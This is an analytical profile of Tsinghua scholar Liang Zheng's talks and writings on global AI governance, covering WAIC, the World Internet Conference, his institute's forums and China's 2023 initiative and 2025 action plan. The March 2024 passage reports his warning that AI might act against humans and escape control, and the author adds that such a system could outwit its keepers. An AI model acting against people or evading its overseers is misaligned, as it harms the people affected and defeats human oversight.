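# Liang Zheng's talks at the World AI Conference and global governance forums

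## Liang Zheng, his institute and the meetings where he speaks

Liang Zheng (梁正) is a Chinese scholar of innovation policy who speaks regularly on how countries should govern artificial intelligence. He is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a vice dean of its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). He speaks at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, his institute's yearly forum, and other meetings in China and abroad. His official profile lists no government post, but he works close to policymaking. His institute's declared purpose is to support China's part in international AI governance, and its dean chairs the national expert committee on AI governance.

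### Posts and training

Liang came to AI from the economics of innovation. According to I-AIIG's profile page, *LIANG Zheng*, he earned a doctorate in economics at Nankai University in 2003 and spent a year at MIT's Industrial Performance Center as a Fulbright scholar in 2012. His research covers science and technology policy, the globalisation of research and development, intellectual property, technical standards and the governance of emerging technology. Neither that list nor the older one in Georgetown University's *Liang Zheng*, a biography from when he was an associate professor, includes AI by name. He also worked on the research behind China's medium- and long-term science and technology programme and sat on the expert group of the Sino-US Innovation Dialogue from 2015 to 2018.

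At Tsinghua, besides his chair in the School of Public Policy and Management and his post at I-AIIG, he is deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy. He also directs the Center for AI Governance, a separate body, as I-AIIG's *Liang Zheng Visits TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) confirms. The similar names may explain why some press reports wrongly call him director of I-AIIG, which Xue Lan heads. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* made this mistake in April 2026.

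### The institute and its prize

Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020 as a university-level research institute. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs its academic committee. According to its overview page, *The Institute for AI International Governance of Tsinghua University*, the institute aims to study the theory and policy of global AI governance, raise Tsinghua's influence, and "provide intellectual support for China's active engagement in this arena". Outside the institute, Xue Lan chairs the Chinese government's expert committee on governing AI and sits on a United Nations committee on public administration, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*.

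The institute publishes reports, runs lectures and a youth competition, and has partnerships with foreign universities, including Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the Technical University of Munich. In April 2026 it also became host to a United Nations University hub on responsible AI, according to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026).

In November 2025 I-AIIG won one of the first UNESCO–Uzbekistan Beruniy Prizes for research on the ethics of AI. Uzbekistan's government proposed the prize, and UNESCO gives it to three winners, who each receive a medal, a certificate and $30,000. At the ceremony in Samarkand on 6 November, Xue accepted the medal from UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, while Liang and his fellow vice dean Xiao Qian attended as guests.

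Accounts differ on who won. Tsinghua University reported that the institute was the laureate, the first research institution on the list. ACDF, the Uzbek foundation that helped to present the prize, named Xue, Liang and Xiao, alongside Virgilio Almeida of Brazil and the France-based pair Susan Perry and Claudia Roda. The two versions are nearly the same, since the total comes to three prizes only if the Tsinghua trio counts as one winner. I-AIIG also described Liang as representing the institute when he lectured to more than 300 young competitors at a laureates' event in August 2026. A Chinese education ministry official saw the award as recognition of the country's progress in AI technology and governance.

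### The World AI Conference

WAIC is both a government event and a trade fair. Several national ministries and the Shanghai government founded it in 2018 to connect AI companies, researchers and developers, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. National ministries still help host it. The hosts listed in the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) include the city, the Foreign Ministry, the state economic planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (which regulates the internet) and six other national bodies.

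The organisers made diplomacy a formal part of the programme in 2024 by adding a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry presented that year's conference as an "open, inclusive, and equitable international platform", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024). In July 2026, President Xi Jinping gave the keynote, and 29 countries used the occasion to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

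WAIC is so large that a single appearance is easy to overrate. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) lists 1,568 experts, 432 foreign guest speakers and nearly 160 forums over four days. It also reports more than 1,100 companies and signed contracts for 32 local AI projects worth over 40.9 billion yuan, about $6 billion. "Speaking at WAIC" can mean addressing heads of government or sitting on a panel in a company's building across town. Liang's 2025 session was one of the smaller ones. He chaired I-AIIG's own forum at an Alibaba site on the Xuhui riverside, and just over 500 people registered to attend.

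### The World Internet Conference

The World Internet Conference began in 2014 as a yearly summit in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province, and became an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing in July 2022. Formally, it is more independent of the state than WAIC is. The World Internet Conference (2024) lists six founders: GSMA, the global association of mobile operators; two Chinese network bodies, one for emergency response and one for internet information; the companies Alibaba and Tencent; and Zhijiang Lab. It has about 190 members from some 40 countries, including institutions, companies and individuals. Its members do not include states, whereas WAICO was founded by countries.

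The World Internet Conference is linked to the government through its leadership. Its *Individual Members* (2023) lists Zhuang Rongwen, then the minister in charge of the Cyberspace Administration, as chair and Francis Gurry, a former head of the UN's intellectual property agency, as vice-chair. Huang Kunming, the head of the Communist Party's Publicity Department, spoke at the inauguration, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Inaugural Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022). Jiaxing Li, writing in the South China Morning Post, described the change of status as part of Beijing's effort to push its vision of global cyberspace. The choice of the country's top internet regulator as chair strongly supports that reading.

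Foreigners still attend the Wuzhen summit. Yan (2026), in *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision*, put attendance in November 2026 at about 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions. A Spanish deputy prime minister, a UN under-secretary-general and Premier Li Qiang addressed the opening. Much of the agenda now concerns AI. The organisers held a ministerial meeting on AI with officials from nearly 20 countries and issued 18 proposals on open AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026).

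The organisation also holds meetings outside Wuzhen. Its Asia-Pacific Summit was held in Hong Kong in April 2026 and organised by the Hong Kong government. Around 1,000 participants were expected, according to Digital Watch's *World Internet Conference Asia-Pacific Summit opens in Hong Kong* (2026). China Daily (2026) listed the Cyberspace Administration's chief engineer, Wu Dong, among the distinguished guests at the summit's forum on AI security.

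### The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum

Liang's institute, I-AIIG, has its own series, which is much smaller and more academic. It started the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in December 2020 with support from the UN Development Programme. I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2020* reports that the first forum had 70 guests and about 200 participants online. A year later, the forum drew more than 70 experts from 20 countries.

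Tsinghua then began holding the forum in other cities, starting with Hong Kong in December 2023, where the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology was co-host. Concordia AI (2023), a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that ran one of the sessions, called it "arguably the most significant governance-focused AI conference in China". Guests at that session included people from the American AI companies Anthropic and xAI and an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator. The 2024 edition took place in Singapore, with the National University of Singapore as a third host, and the 2025 edition in Melbourne, where the University of Melbourne joined them. Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) put the Melbourne turnout at nearly 100 experts.

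Universities run this series, and no Chinese ministry appears among the hosts, but speakers still present official policy. In Singapore, Tsinghua's vice president Yang Bin used his opening speech to present a string of Chinese government initiatives, according to Koh, Norhashim and colleagues in *International AI Coorperation and Governance Forum*. In the same session, Guo Yike, provost of the Hong Kong university, raised a problem that an official summary of WAIC would probably leave out. He described building the city's first large language model and having to choose whose values to train into it. Copying the principles behind GPT, OpenAI's model, risked a conflict with national policy, while following Beijing's standards could undercut Hong Kong's separate system.

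### Two ideas the talks take for granted

Liang seldom explains "agile governance" or China's 2023 initiative on AI, and a listener who knows neither will miss much of his argument.

Agile governance means regulating a fast-changing technology through early, limited rules that officials revise often. Xue Lan is one of the people who brought the idea into Chinese policymaking. In *Agile Governance*, a 2026 podcast episode, he told Kaiser Kuo that regulators normally review all the evidence, draft a complete set of rules, and send the draft through experts and stakeholders. With AI, the technology has changed by the time they finish. Xue said regulators therefore have to give up on being comprehensive, move quickly, and stop treating companies as opponents in a game of cat and mouse.

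China's interim regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, is a fair example. According to CGTN (2024), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, it requires providers to mark AI-generated images and videos and forbids content that infringes people's rights over their own likeness. A rule on "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes, had taken effect seven months earlier and already required labels on machine-generated pictures and video. Regulators wrote a narrow rule and then a wider, interim one rather than waiting for a single AI law.

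The drawback is that a company cannot know what the next rule will require or when it will come. Kuo's outline of the conversation lists "regulatory uncertainty by design" and the question of whether China's 2021 crackdown on technology companies was a failure of the model or "agility of a different kind". He also asked whether the method can work outside China's political system.

The Global AI Governance Initiative is the international counterpart. China launched this statement of principles in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit on its overseas infrastructure programme. Tsinghua University's *Industry experts call for AI governance, cooperation* (2023), a republished Xinhua report, gives the main points:

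- Countries should exchange information, prevent risks together, and make AI more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable.
- They should build governance frameworks and standards on broad consensus, "with full respect for policies and practices among countries".
- They should discuss, within the United Nations, setting up an international institution to govern AI.
- They should help developing countries to close the gap in AI and to strengthen their own capacity to govern it.

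The clause on respect leaves each government free to keep its own domestic rules, so the proposed consensus is limited. The clause on the United Nations favours a body where every country has a seat over smaller groups such as the G7. Liang often returns to the last point in his talks, calling it the capability gap, by which he means the difference between countries in computing power, data, skills and institutions. Later Chinese documents, including the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, build on the same principles. The Global Governance Initiative, a broader Chinese programme of 2025 that is not specific to AI, causes some confusion because its name is nearly identical and Liang has spoken in support of it too.

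### How his words reach the public

Liang appears at many meetings, but the public record of what he says there is patchy, mainly because he is often the chair. A chair introduces the speakers, asks questions and keeps time, and write-ups leave that out. I-AIIG's *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his own institute's write-up of the WAIC session at the Alibaba site, summarises the remarks of about a dozen people. It names Liang once, as moderator, and reports nothing he said.

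The evidence for Melbourne is weaker. I-AIIG's *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* lists Liang as moderator of a panel on AI in industry and as a speaker on another about governance and human development. Tsinghua's news report on the forum doesn't mention him. The agenda is decent evidence of the role the organisers gave him, but it doesn't show what he argued or whether he attended.

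The usual source for a speech by Liang is an organiser's summary. In April 2026 he gave the keynote at an online conference that I-AIIG ran with a research institute in Barcelona, which I-AIIG summarised in *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026). Such summaries are probably reliable on his main points, because the institute has a strong incentive to report its vice dean accurately. They are less reliable on what he emphasised and how he answered hostile questions. Even the Singapore report, which has named rapporteurs and covers far more ground, condenses each opening speech to a few paragraphs.

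State media select more heavily from what he says, favoring support for government policy. When Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for international cooperation on AI in September 2025, China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025) printed Liang's views on it, labeled as excerpts from an interview. About a week later, CGTN's *Expert* (2025), a clip of under two minutes, showed him praising the Global Governance Initiative. There is no reason to think that either outlet invented anything, but editors who want an expert to explain the value of a government plan will keep the sentences that do so, and would cut any reservations first. His agreement with official policy is therefore easy to document, but the lack of published criticism is poor evidence that he has none.

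The articles Liang publishes under his own name are the best guide to the views he wants to be known for. One, on China's role in shaping AI governance, first appeared in China Daily in February 2025, and Tsinghua University's *梁正:中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* (2025) summarizes it in Chinese. He chose the argument himself, but he was writing for a state newspaper with an international readership.

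## 2020 to early 2025: why rules help industry and why China must take part

Three texts show what Liang argued in these years: an interview from March 2024, the summary of a talk he gave in Macau a month later, and a newspaper article from February 2025. None comes from WAIC or the World Internet Conference. Most of the remarks on record from the earlier years are by Xue Lan, his dean.

### 2020 to 2023: Xue Lan in front

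Liang may well have taken part in his institute's forum from the start. I-AIIG's *About Previous Forums* (2024) does not mention him, but so short a summary could easily omit a panel chaired by a vice dean. The 2020 forum was about cooperation after COVID-19. The 2021 forum was about building a balanced and inclusive system of AI governance, and its livestream had 3 million views. The December 2022 forum drew more than 100 experts and over 7 million views. The institute names eight keynote speakers for the 2023 forum in Hong Kong, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

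Liang did not speak in the 2021 session on AI rule-making at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy. Xue is the only Tsinghua speaker listed in the programme, IGF's *Open Forum 5 Development and Rule Making on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and in the transcript. The Cyberspace Administration's international bureau hosted that session and another on AI in June 2025. Liang is not on the 2025 speaker list either (IGF, *Open Forum #33 Building an International AI Cooperation Ecosystem*, 2025).

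Liang later used much of the same material as Xue's short talk in 2021. According to the IGF transcript, *OF #5 Development and Rule-Making on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Xue said that no single country could deal with AI's worst effects. He warned that without global rules, countries might compete by lowering their standards and end up in a new arms race. He wanted AI governance to draw on the treaties and institutions for nuclear weapons, space, climate change and the internet. He also said China wanted discussion based in the UN, no dominance by a few countries, no "decoupling" of national technology sectors, and enough room for AI to develop fast.

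### March 2024: red lines as a help to industry

In an interview with CGTN, which Tsinghua reposted on 5 March 2024, Liang argued that regulations and standards help the AI industry develop better. He said AI companies already felt that they were not developing very fast and thought that norms would slow them further. He replied that an industry without a "red line" runs greater risks as it develops. A red line here is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the commercial benefit.

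In the published version, he did not explain how a limit lowers a company's risk. Two explanations are plausible. A serious accident at one company could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each gains if the most reckless one has to stop. Clear limits could also let a company invest without fearing a sudden ban, though this fits poorly with agile governance, which revises rules often.

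Some people in Chinese industry accepted a version of Liang's view that put development first. At the forum that I-AIIG held during WAIC on 4 July 2024, Liu Jiaqi, an AI governance expert at Huawei, described a broad consensus on speeding up AI development and using governance to safeguard it. I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) reports remarks by Liu and many others at the forum, but none by Liang.

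Later in the interview, Liang warned of a much larger danger, that AI "may act against human beings". He called the inner workings of large AI models a "black box" and described the danger as an "uncontrollable risk", because scientists cannot yet explain emergent abilities, skills that appear in large models without anyone designing them. He compared reasoning with such a system to telling a monkey what it should do. Since communication fails, he said, "you can only put it in the zoo or make some restrictions compulsorily".

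The zoo comparison supports compulsory limits over voluntary promises, but zoos work because the keepers are cleverer than the monkeys. People who worry about losing control of AI are usually thinking of a system that can outwit its keepers, and compulsory limits are much less reassuring against one like that.

The claim that rules help industry is also weaker for larger dangers. A company that labels its AI-generated pictures may win its users' trust and so recover some of the cost. But when a company pays for precautions against losing control of a model, everybody shares the benefit, and a competitor that skips them can get ahead.

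Angela Zhang, a scholar of Chinese law at the University of Hong Kong, saw the same problem among governments. In a session on frontier AI (the most capable models) at the Hong Kong forum in December 2023, she said that geopolitical tension was leading countries to regulate AI too little, according to a report by Concordia AI. She wanted politicians to talk less about competition and export controls and more about common interests. Liang does not appear in that report, so it does not show his views.

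Zhang's observation is a problem for Liang's argument. If rules made an industry stronger, governments in a race should want more of them. Their reluctance suggests they don't believe this, or believe it only of rules that their rivals must follow too. Liang's case for red lines therefore also needs the claim that the main competitors must agree on them.

### Climate change, arms control and China's seat

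In the same interview, he told CGTN that common risks need common rules, so Britain's AI Safety Summit and any special agency for regulating AI "must involve China". He added, "This is the same as climate change. You can't solve this problem without China."

The comparison with climate change supports Liang's argument much better on the "uncontrollable" risk than on everyday misuse. Greenhouse gases warm the whole planet wherever they come from, so no group of countries can protect itself by cutting only its own emissions. Similarly, if a developer anywhere lost control of a very capable system, the harm might not stay in one country, and China is among the few countries able to build such systems. But a government can do a good deal about deepfakes and fraud with its own laws, even if the culprits are abroad.

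As evidence, Liang said that China might have more people using digital tools than any other country, so it may meet many problems first. That is a good reason for other countries to study China's experience, but it does not show that they would fail without China.

Liang blamed the United States and some other Western countries for shutting others out of AI development in the name of "so-called security and value", which he said could split international governance into separate systems. He pointed out that countries managed to agree on nuclear arms control during the Cold War, and asked why they could not do the same on the possible threats of AI. The question is fair, since the Cold War agreements show that rivals need not settle their differences first. But the example also weakens the argument for his preference for the UN, because the main arms control deals of that period were between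 two superpowers. The exclusion was also only partial, as China had attended the British summit in November 2023 and signed its declaration.

### Macau and Singapore, 2024

At the United Nations University's conference in Macau in April 2024, Liang chaired the session on ethics and regulation and gave a talk in it, "Global AI Governance: Current Situation and the Chinese Approach". Nearly 500 people attended the conference, and Xue gave a keynote on agile governance, according to I-AIIG's *Xue Lan attends the UNU Macau AI Conference 2024* (2024).

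I-AIIG's *UNU Macau AI Conference 2024* (2024) summarizes Liang's comparison of AI governance in China, the United States and the European Union, printing his name in Western order as Zheng Liang. He said that China had issued initiatives, guidelines and laws under the motto "People-Centered and AI for Good", and that the United States stressed safety, transparency and non-discrimination while trying to balance privacy with the growth of its industry. For the European Union, he highlighted standards and certification. The summary does not mention the EU's AI Act, a binding law that the European Parliament had passed the month before the conference, so it makes the three systems look more alike than they were.

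Liang said diverging national policies and a widening AI gap between countries were obstacles to a global framework. He expected the UN to act as a "balancer and guide" and recommended that governments, companies and other groups work within it.

Another speaker in the session, Ansgar Koene, who works on AI regulation at the accounting firm EY, was more hopeful about the first problem. He agreed that each jurisdiction had chosen its own approach, but he found six areas in which they were converging, including core principles, rules scaled to risk, and cooperation with industry and with each other. If Koene was right, the main obstacle is countries' distrust of each other to keep the rules, more than disagreement over what the rules should be.

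Liang moderated the panel on AI in the public sector at the Singapore forum in December 2024. The rapporteurs, Koh and colleagues, summarise the discussion without separating out his part, so the views they report cannot be attributed to him. The five panellists came from India, Switzerland, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore. They talked about Hong Kong's generative AI tools for officials and South Korea's work on detecting deepfakes, and warned against replacing too much human contact with chatbots. One suggestion was "digital fasting", with places set aside for people to meet in person.

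Xue's keynote in Singapore is more relevant to what Liang wrote next. Xue divided the faults of international AI governance into deficits of legitimacy, fairness and effectiveness. Two months later, Liang complained in print of a lack of "openness, fairness and effectiveness". These categories look more like the institute's shared position than one man's idea. Xue also released a report in Singapore on governing AI through wide consultation, which I-AIIG had led and drafted, according to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2024 Opens* (2024).

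### February 2025: the China Daily article

Liang (2025), in *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, set out the fullest version of his case. He wrote it for China Daily, which published it on 6 February. The argument for joint action has four steps:

1. AI's capabilities are growing exponentially, and large models are becoming more autonomous.
2. The existing arrangements for governing AI cannot keep pace.
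3. Unless governments prepare rules in advance, AI could outrun regulation, "leading to catastrophic consequences".
4. AI crosses borders and no country can manage the risks alone, so countries must act together, and now.

The third step needs more support than he gives it. He names deepfakes, fraud and autonomous weapons as dangers. Deepfakes and fraud do serious harm, but it is hard to see either causing a catastrophe by itself, and he does not describe how weapons would. He also warns of AI "spiraling out of human control" and says it is approaching a "technological singularity", the supposed point after which machines improve too fast for people to follow. The danger from the CGTN interview, a system that nobody understands and that acts against people, would best justify his urgency, but he leaves that explanation out.

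Liang then gives some credit to the safety summits in Britain and South Korea, the safety institutes in the United States, Canada, Britain, Singapore and Japan, and the UN's advisory body on AI. He sees three obstacles. Western countries have formed "exclusive circles" for ideological reasons, which loses them the trust that a global agreement needs. Many poorer countries lack infrastructure, technical resources and trained people, so AI's disruptions will hit them harder. And countries compete to shape the world's standards.

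He presents China as the answer to all three. He credits it with having a robust legal framework, high technical standards and ethical guidelines at home. Abroad, he points to its 2023 Initiative, its support for an open mechanism within the UN, and its plan to help other countries build their AI capacity. He also speaks of "Eastern wisdom" and praises China's flexible governance, which brings officials, scientists and companies together.

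This half of the article is uneven advocacy. Liang presents competition over standards as a fault of the system but doesn't ask whether China competes too. China offers its own philosophy as a guide for the world, so it plainly wants to influence the rules.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for "equal emphasis on development and security". Liang goes further and reports China's view that "the failure to achieve development constitutes the greatest insecurity", but he does not say which countries he means. That view is reasonable for a country with few computers and engineers. It works against his own warning when applied to the countries building the most powerful models, because faster development there would widen the gap between capabilities and rules.

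### National work first, or a binding treaty

The argument's four steps leave open what acting together would involve. Two foreign guests at WAIC in July 2024 gave nearly opposite answers. Both spoke at I-AIIG's forum and, the next day, at Concordia AI's.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, thought that countries should work on AI safety domestically before seeking international agreement. He called the first step "safety in parallel" and the second "safety by agreement", Concordia AI (2024) reported. National leaders might find it hard to agree on AI safety straight away, but policy and technical experts in China and the United States could meanwhile compare their best practices, which could help prepare for a high-level deal. I-AIIG reported that he also told its forum that American academics lacked computing power and had few ways into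 policymaking, while Chinese scholars played a larger part.

Sheehan's approach somewhat weakens Liang's complaint about exclusive circles, because China does not need an invitation to test its own models or restrain its own companies, and it had already begun to write rules. But separate national efforts do not relieve the pressure Zhang described. If each government fears falling behind, those efforts may all be weak.

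Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, wanted the UN to introduce globally binding agreements. All parties would have to consent, and regulatory measures would stop some countries from undermining others. He told the Concordia AI forum that countries could begin by signing a framework convention with broad principles and a procedure for adding detailed protocols later. He thought people were probably underestimating how fast AI would develop, so the rules had to anticipate future systems.

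The treaty would directly address Zhang's worry, because no government would have to restrain its industry alone. But it would be hard to get consent from rivals who need the treaty because they distrust each other. Sheehan's plan is easier to start and doesn't rule out a treaty later.

Liang shares Cass-Beggs's preference for the UN and his sense of urgency, but he never says whether the rules should bind anyone or who would check that countries obey them. This is a large omission for someone who warns of catastrophe, and his climate comparison shows why it matters. The UN climate convention of 1992 has the same design that Cass-Beggs proposed, and nearly every country joined it, including China, but global emissions kept rising for decades afterwards.

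## July to December 2025: the Shanghai conference and China's action plan

Liang's February article left open what governments would do together. On 26 July 2025, WAIC published the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which gave a partial answer. Over the next three months, Liang discussed the plan and other Chinese AI initiatives in two signed articles, comments to two newspapers and a television programme.

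### The forum on 27 July

The day after the plan came out, Liang moderated I-AIIG's forum on "win-win cooperation and joint governance". Nearly half a million people watched online, by I-AIIG's count.

Much of the programme was about China and the United States. Zou Xiaoli of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a body for unofficial diplomacy, said the two countries would achieve nothing by working against each other. Xue Lan then moderated a conversation between Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, and Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft. Cui asked both countries to drop zero-sum thinking. Mundie expected AI to grow from a tool into a partner and wanted a stable framework between the two powers to reduce misunderstandings. Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, spoke more about the models themselves and wanted them to be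 "innately good". She called for better training and supervision of developers and for rules suited to each industry.

Xue also released a report, *From Consensus to Action*. It recommends agile governance, more inclusive international networks and "security zones" in which the major countries could cooperate. It also lists fragile consensus, weak enforcement and uneven execution as obstacles.

The closing roundtable, moderated by Xiong Yu of the University of Surrey, was more critical. Nicole Wong, an official in the Malaysian deputy prime minister's office, said that deepfakes and AI scams cross borders while regulations remain uneven and standards fragmented. John Higgins, chair of the International AI Governance Association, said that the United States was fixated on winning a race, Europe held discussions and China built frameworks, "but overall coordination is lacking". He wanted international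 organisations to lead on rules and standards. According to China Daily, Premier Li Qiang had also described global AI governance as fragmented and asked for more coordination at the opening of WAIC the day before.

### What the plan contains

The plan has six principles: AI for good, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. Its 13 actions cover subjects from data centres to public services. The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), includes some fairly concrete measures:

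- Countries would agree on standards for how efficiently AI uses energy and water, and would promote low-power chips.
- Leading AI countries would help to build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. A test in one country could then count in another, provided that both accepted the method.
- Those countries would also set up joint laboratories, training programmes and shared data sets with developing countries.

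The action plan is an appeal. Its English version uses the phrase "we need to" more than 20 times, sets no deadlines or budgets, and makes no agency responsible for any action. The plan relies on other organisations for coordination. It calls for the International Telecommunication Union and two other standards bodies to play a role, and supports two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This partly meets Higgins's wish for international organisations to lead.

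Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, published soon after the conference, credits the plan with detailed safety proposals, including shared testing, emergency response and the exchange of information about threats. But it calls the plan's practical effect uncertain, because WAIC had issued it, rather than the central government directly, and nobody had publicly identified the government bodies or mechanisms that would carry it out. The plan's text does not identify them either. WAIC's role as issuer matters less, since the premier opened the conference and the Foreign Ministry published the plan.

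### Liang's reading: from consensus to action

On the day of the forum, Liang told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the plan would let more developing countries and smaller companies take part in AI innovation. He called this both openness about technology and "a fair sharing of development opportunities" (Zhang and Chen, 2025, *China issues action plan for global AI governance*).

Open source makes part of that claim plausible. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, a small firm in a poor country can adapt it without paying to train its own. The firm still needs chips, electricity and engineers, which Liang had said many poorer countries lack. The plan's actions on infrastructure and training address those shortages, but they are only requests for richer countries to help.

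Liang (2025) argued the case at greater length in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column that Xinhua published on 15 August. He repeated his February warning about a "technological singularity" and described the existing consensus on governing AI as "fragile, weakly binding, and uneven in implementation". Almost the same diagnosis appears in the report that Xue had released at the forum. Liang responded that China had moved from a set of principles in 2023 to an action plan in less than two years, "translating shared values into shared actions".

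That overstates what had happened. The plan is a more detailed list of things countries might do, and Liang did not explain who would go first, who would pay or what would follow if nobody acted. He also left out the global cooperation organisation, the future WAICO, which Li Qiang had proposed on the day the plan came out and which was the obvious candidate to carry out some of the work.

Liang cited a word count as part of his evidence for the plan's spirit of solidarity. He reported that "global" appears 20 times, "international" 16 times, and expressions such as "sharing" and "joint building" 29 times. The first two figures are about right for the English version, but several of those uses are in names, such as the Global South and the International Telecommunication Union. The count also doesn't show who will do the work.

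He also wrote that China had released the plan jointly with "its international partners" and that the plan reflected broad international consensus. The published text lists no partners or signatories. Foreign governments attended WAIC, and Concordia AI reported that more than 30 countries and international organisations joined a ministerial meeting there, but their attendance does not show that they endorsed the plan.

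Liang said that the plan "pioneers the idea of sustainable AI", although France and two UN agencies had already launched a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI at the Paris summit that February. Common standards for energy and water would still be useful. He also praised the proposals for shared data sets and for a worldwide compliance system for open-source software, which could make it easier for developers to reuse each other's work lawfully.

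The column has almost nothing on safety. Liang listed the plan's ideas on energy, industry, data and open source, but not the joint testing or threat-sharing that Concordia AI picked out. He wrote that "the ultimate goal of AI governance is development". His emphasis had changed markedly since 2024, when he told CGTN that AI might act against human beings, though a short column cannot cover all 13 actions and Xinhua's foreign readers may well care more about growth.

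Liang compared China's plan with the American one, which the White House had published three days earlier. He quoted its aims of stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment" and of getting allies to adopt American export controls. The quotations support his view that Washington saw AI as a contest. But he was comparing a national strategy with an appeal to other countries. China's plans for its own AI industry, which he wrote about in October, would make a fairer comparison.

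### Helping others abroad, competing at home

On 23 September, Li Qiang presented the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative at a meeting in New York. "AI+" means adding AI to existing activities such as teaching, medicine and manufacturing. The *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as "inherently empowering" and calls for integrating it deeply into economic and social development.

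In interview excerpts China Daily published three days later, Liang set out five priorities: public well-being, technological progress, industrial use, culture and talent. On culture, he said many AI systems learn mainly from English-language data, and he wanted countries to develop uses that respect other languages and traditions. On talent, he called human expertise the decisive factor and said it was unevenly spread around the world.

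Liang's main argument was that past industrial revolutions succeeded through the widespread adoption of new technologies, not merely through their invention. If the same holds for AI, a developing country can gain a great deal by using it well in schools, clinics and factories, even if it never builds a leading model. This is Liang's most persuasive case for poorer countries benefiting from AI, because they wouldn't have to catch up with China or the United States first.

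The drawback is that a country running its public services on foreign models depends on the supplier to keep them available and affordable. The supplier also decides which values to train into the model, which is a version of the problem Guo Yike had described in Singapore. Training local engineers would help, which may be why Liang emphasized talent so much.

In early October, Liang appeared in a CGTN programme about the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had proposed on 1 September. The initiative extends beyond AI, and its principles include the sovereign equality of states, multilateralism and practical results. Liang said that diverging national interests and rapid technological change made AI hard to govern. He thought the initiative offered "helpful ideas and guidelines" and could help to build a system that was "not about winners or losers". In the reported remarks, he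 didn't explain how. Governments can accept a principle like sovereign equality and still disagree about export controls or safety tests.

*'AI Plus' empowers the development of new quality productive forces* (Liang, 2025), an article for CGTN on 27 October, was mainly about China's domestic programme. Liang described the spread of AI through the economy as a way of "building new national competitive advantages". He said that China had more large models than any other country, but that its computing power was unevenly distributed and its data varied in quality and did not circulate easily. He proposed a national system for allocating computing power among regions, better data sets and wider use of Chinese hardware and software. He also said that agile governance would help, through rules graded by category and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which companies can test products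 before the full rules apply.

At the end of the article, he wrote that China should gradually form "de facto norms with international influence" by providing technology and standards. A de facto norm is one that people follow because the products they use are built that way. If hospitals in 30 countries ran on Chinese models, for example, Chinese technical standards could become normal there without a treaty or a vote.

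This is the clearest mechanism for spreading common rules in anything Liang published in these months. It could work, since American technology companies have long shaped the world's habits in the same way. But it is competition over standards, which his February article listed among the obstacles to global governance. It also differs from what Higgins wanted, because the supplier leads instead of an international organisation.

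Liang therefore answers neither critic in these texts. On Concordia AI's question, he names no body or procedure for carrying out the Action Plan. On Higgins's complaint, he agrees that countries should work together and mentions "bilateral and multilateral mechanisms" for helping developing countries, but does not say how rival powers' efforts would fit together. He presumably knew of the complaint, since he had chaired the forum where Higgins spoke.

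### Macau, Wuzhen and Melbourne

Liang again served as chair at the United Nations University's conference in Macau in late October, for a side event on AI and sustainable development. He also met the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, to discuss cooperation on AI ethics and governance. I-AIIG's *AI for Humanity* (2025) reports the session's general conclusions, such as the need to narrow the digital gap, but not Liang's own views.

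There is no sign that Liang spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) quotes several officials and executives on AI governance there, but not Liang, and neither English nor Chinese coverage appears to quote him. One of those speakers, Lu Wei of the Cyber Security Association of China, argued that strong security safeguards innovation, a position close to Liang's 2024 case for red lines.

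At Wuzhen on 9 November, Higgins presented a report on AI standards that his association had written with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, according to SESEC's *Global AI Standards Development Report Released in China in 2025*. Some of the coordination he wanted was evidently possible among technical experts.

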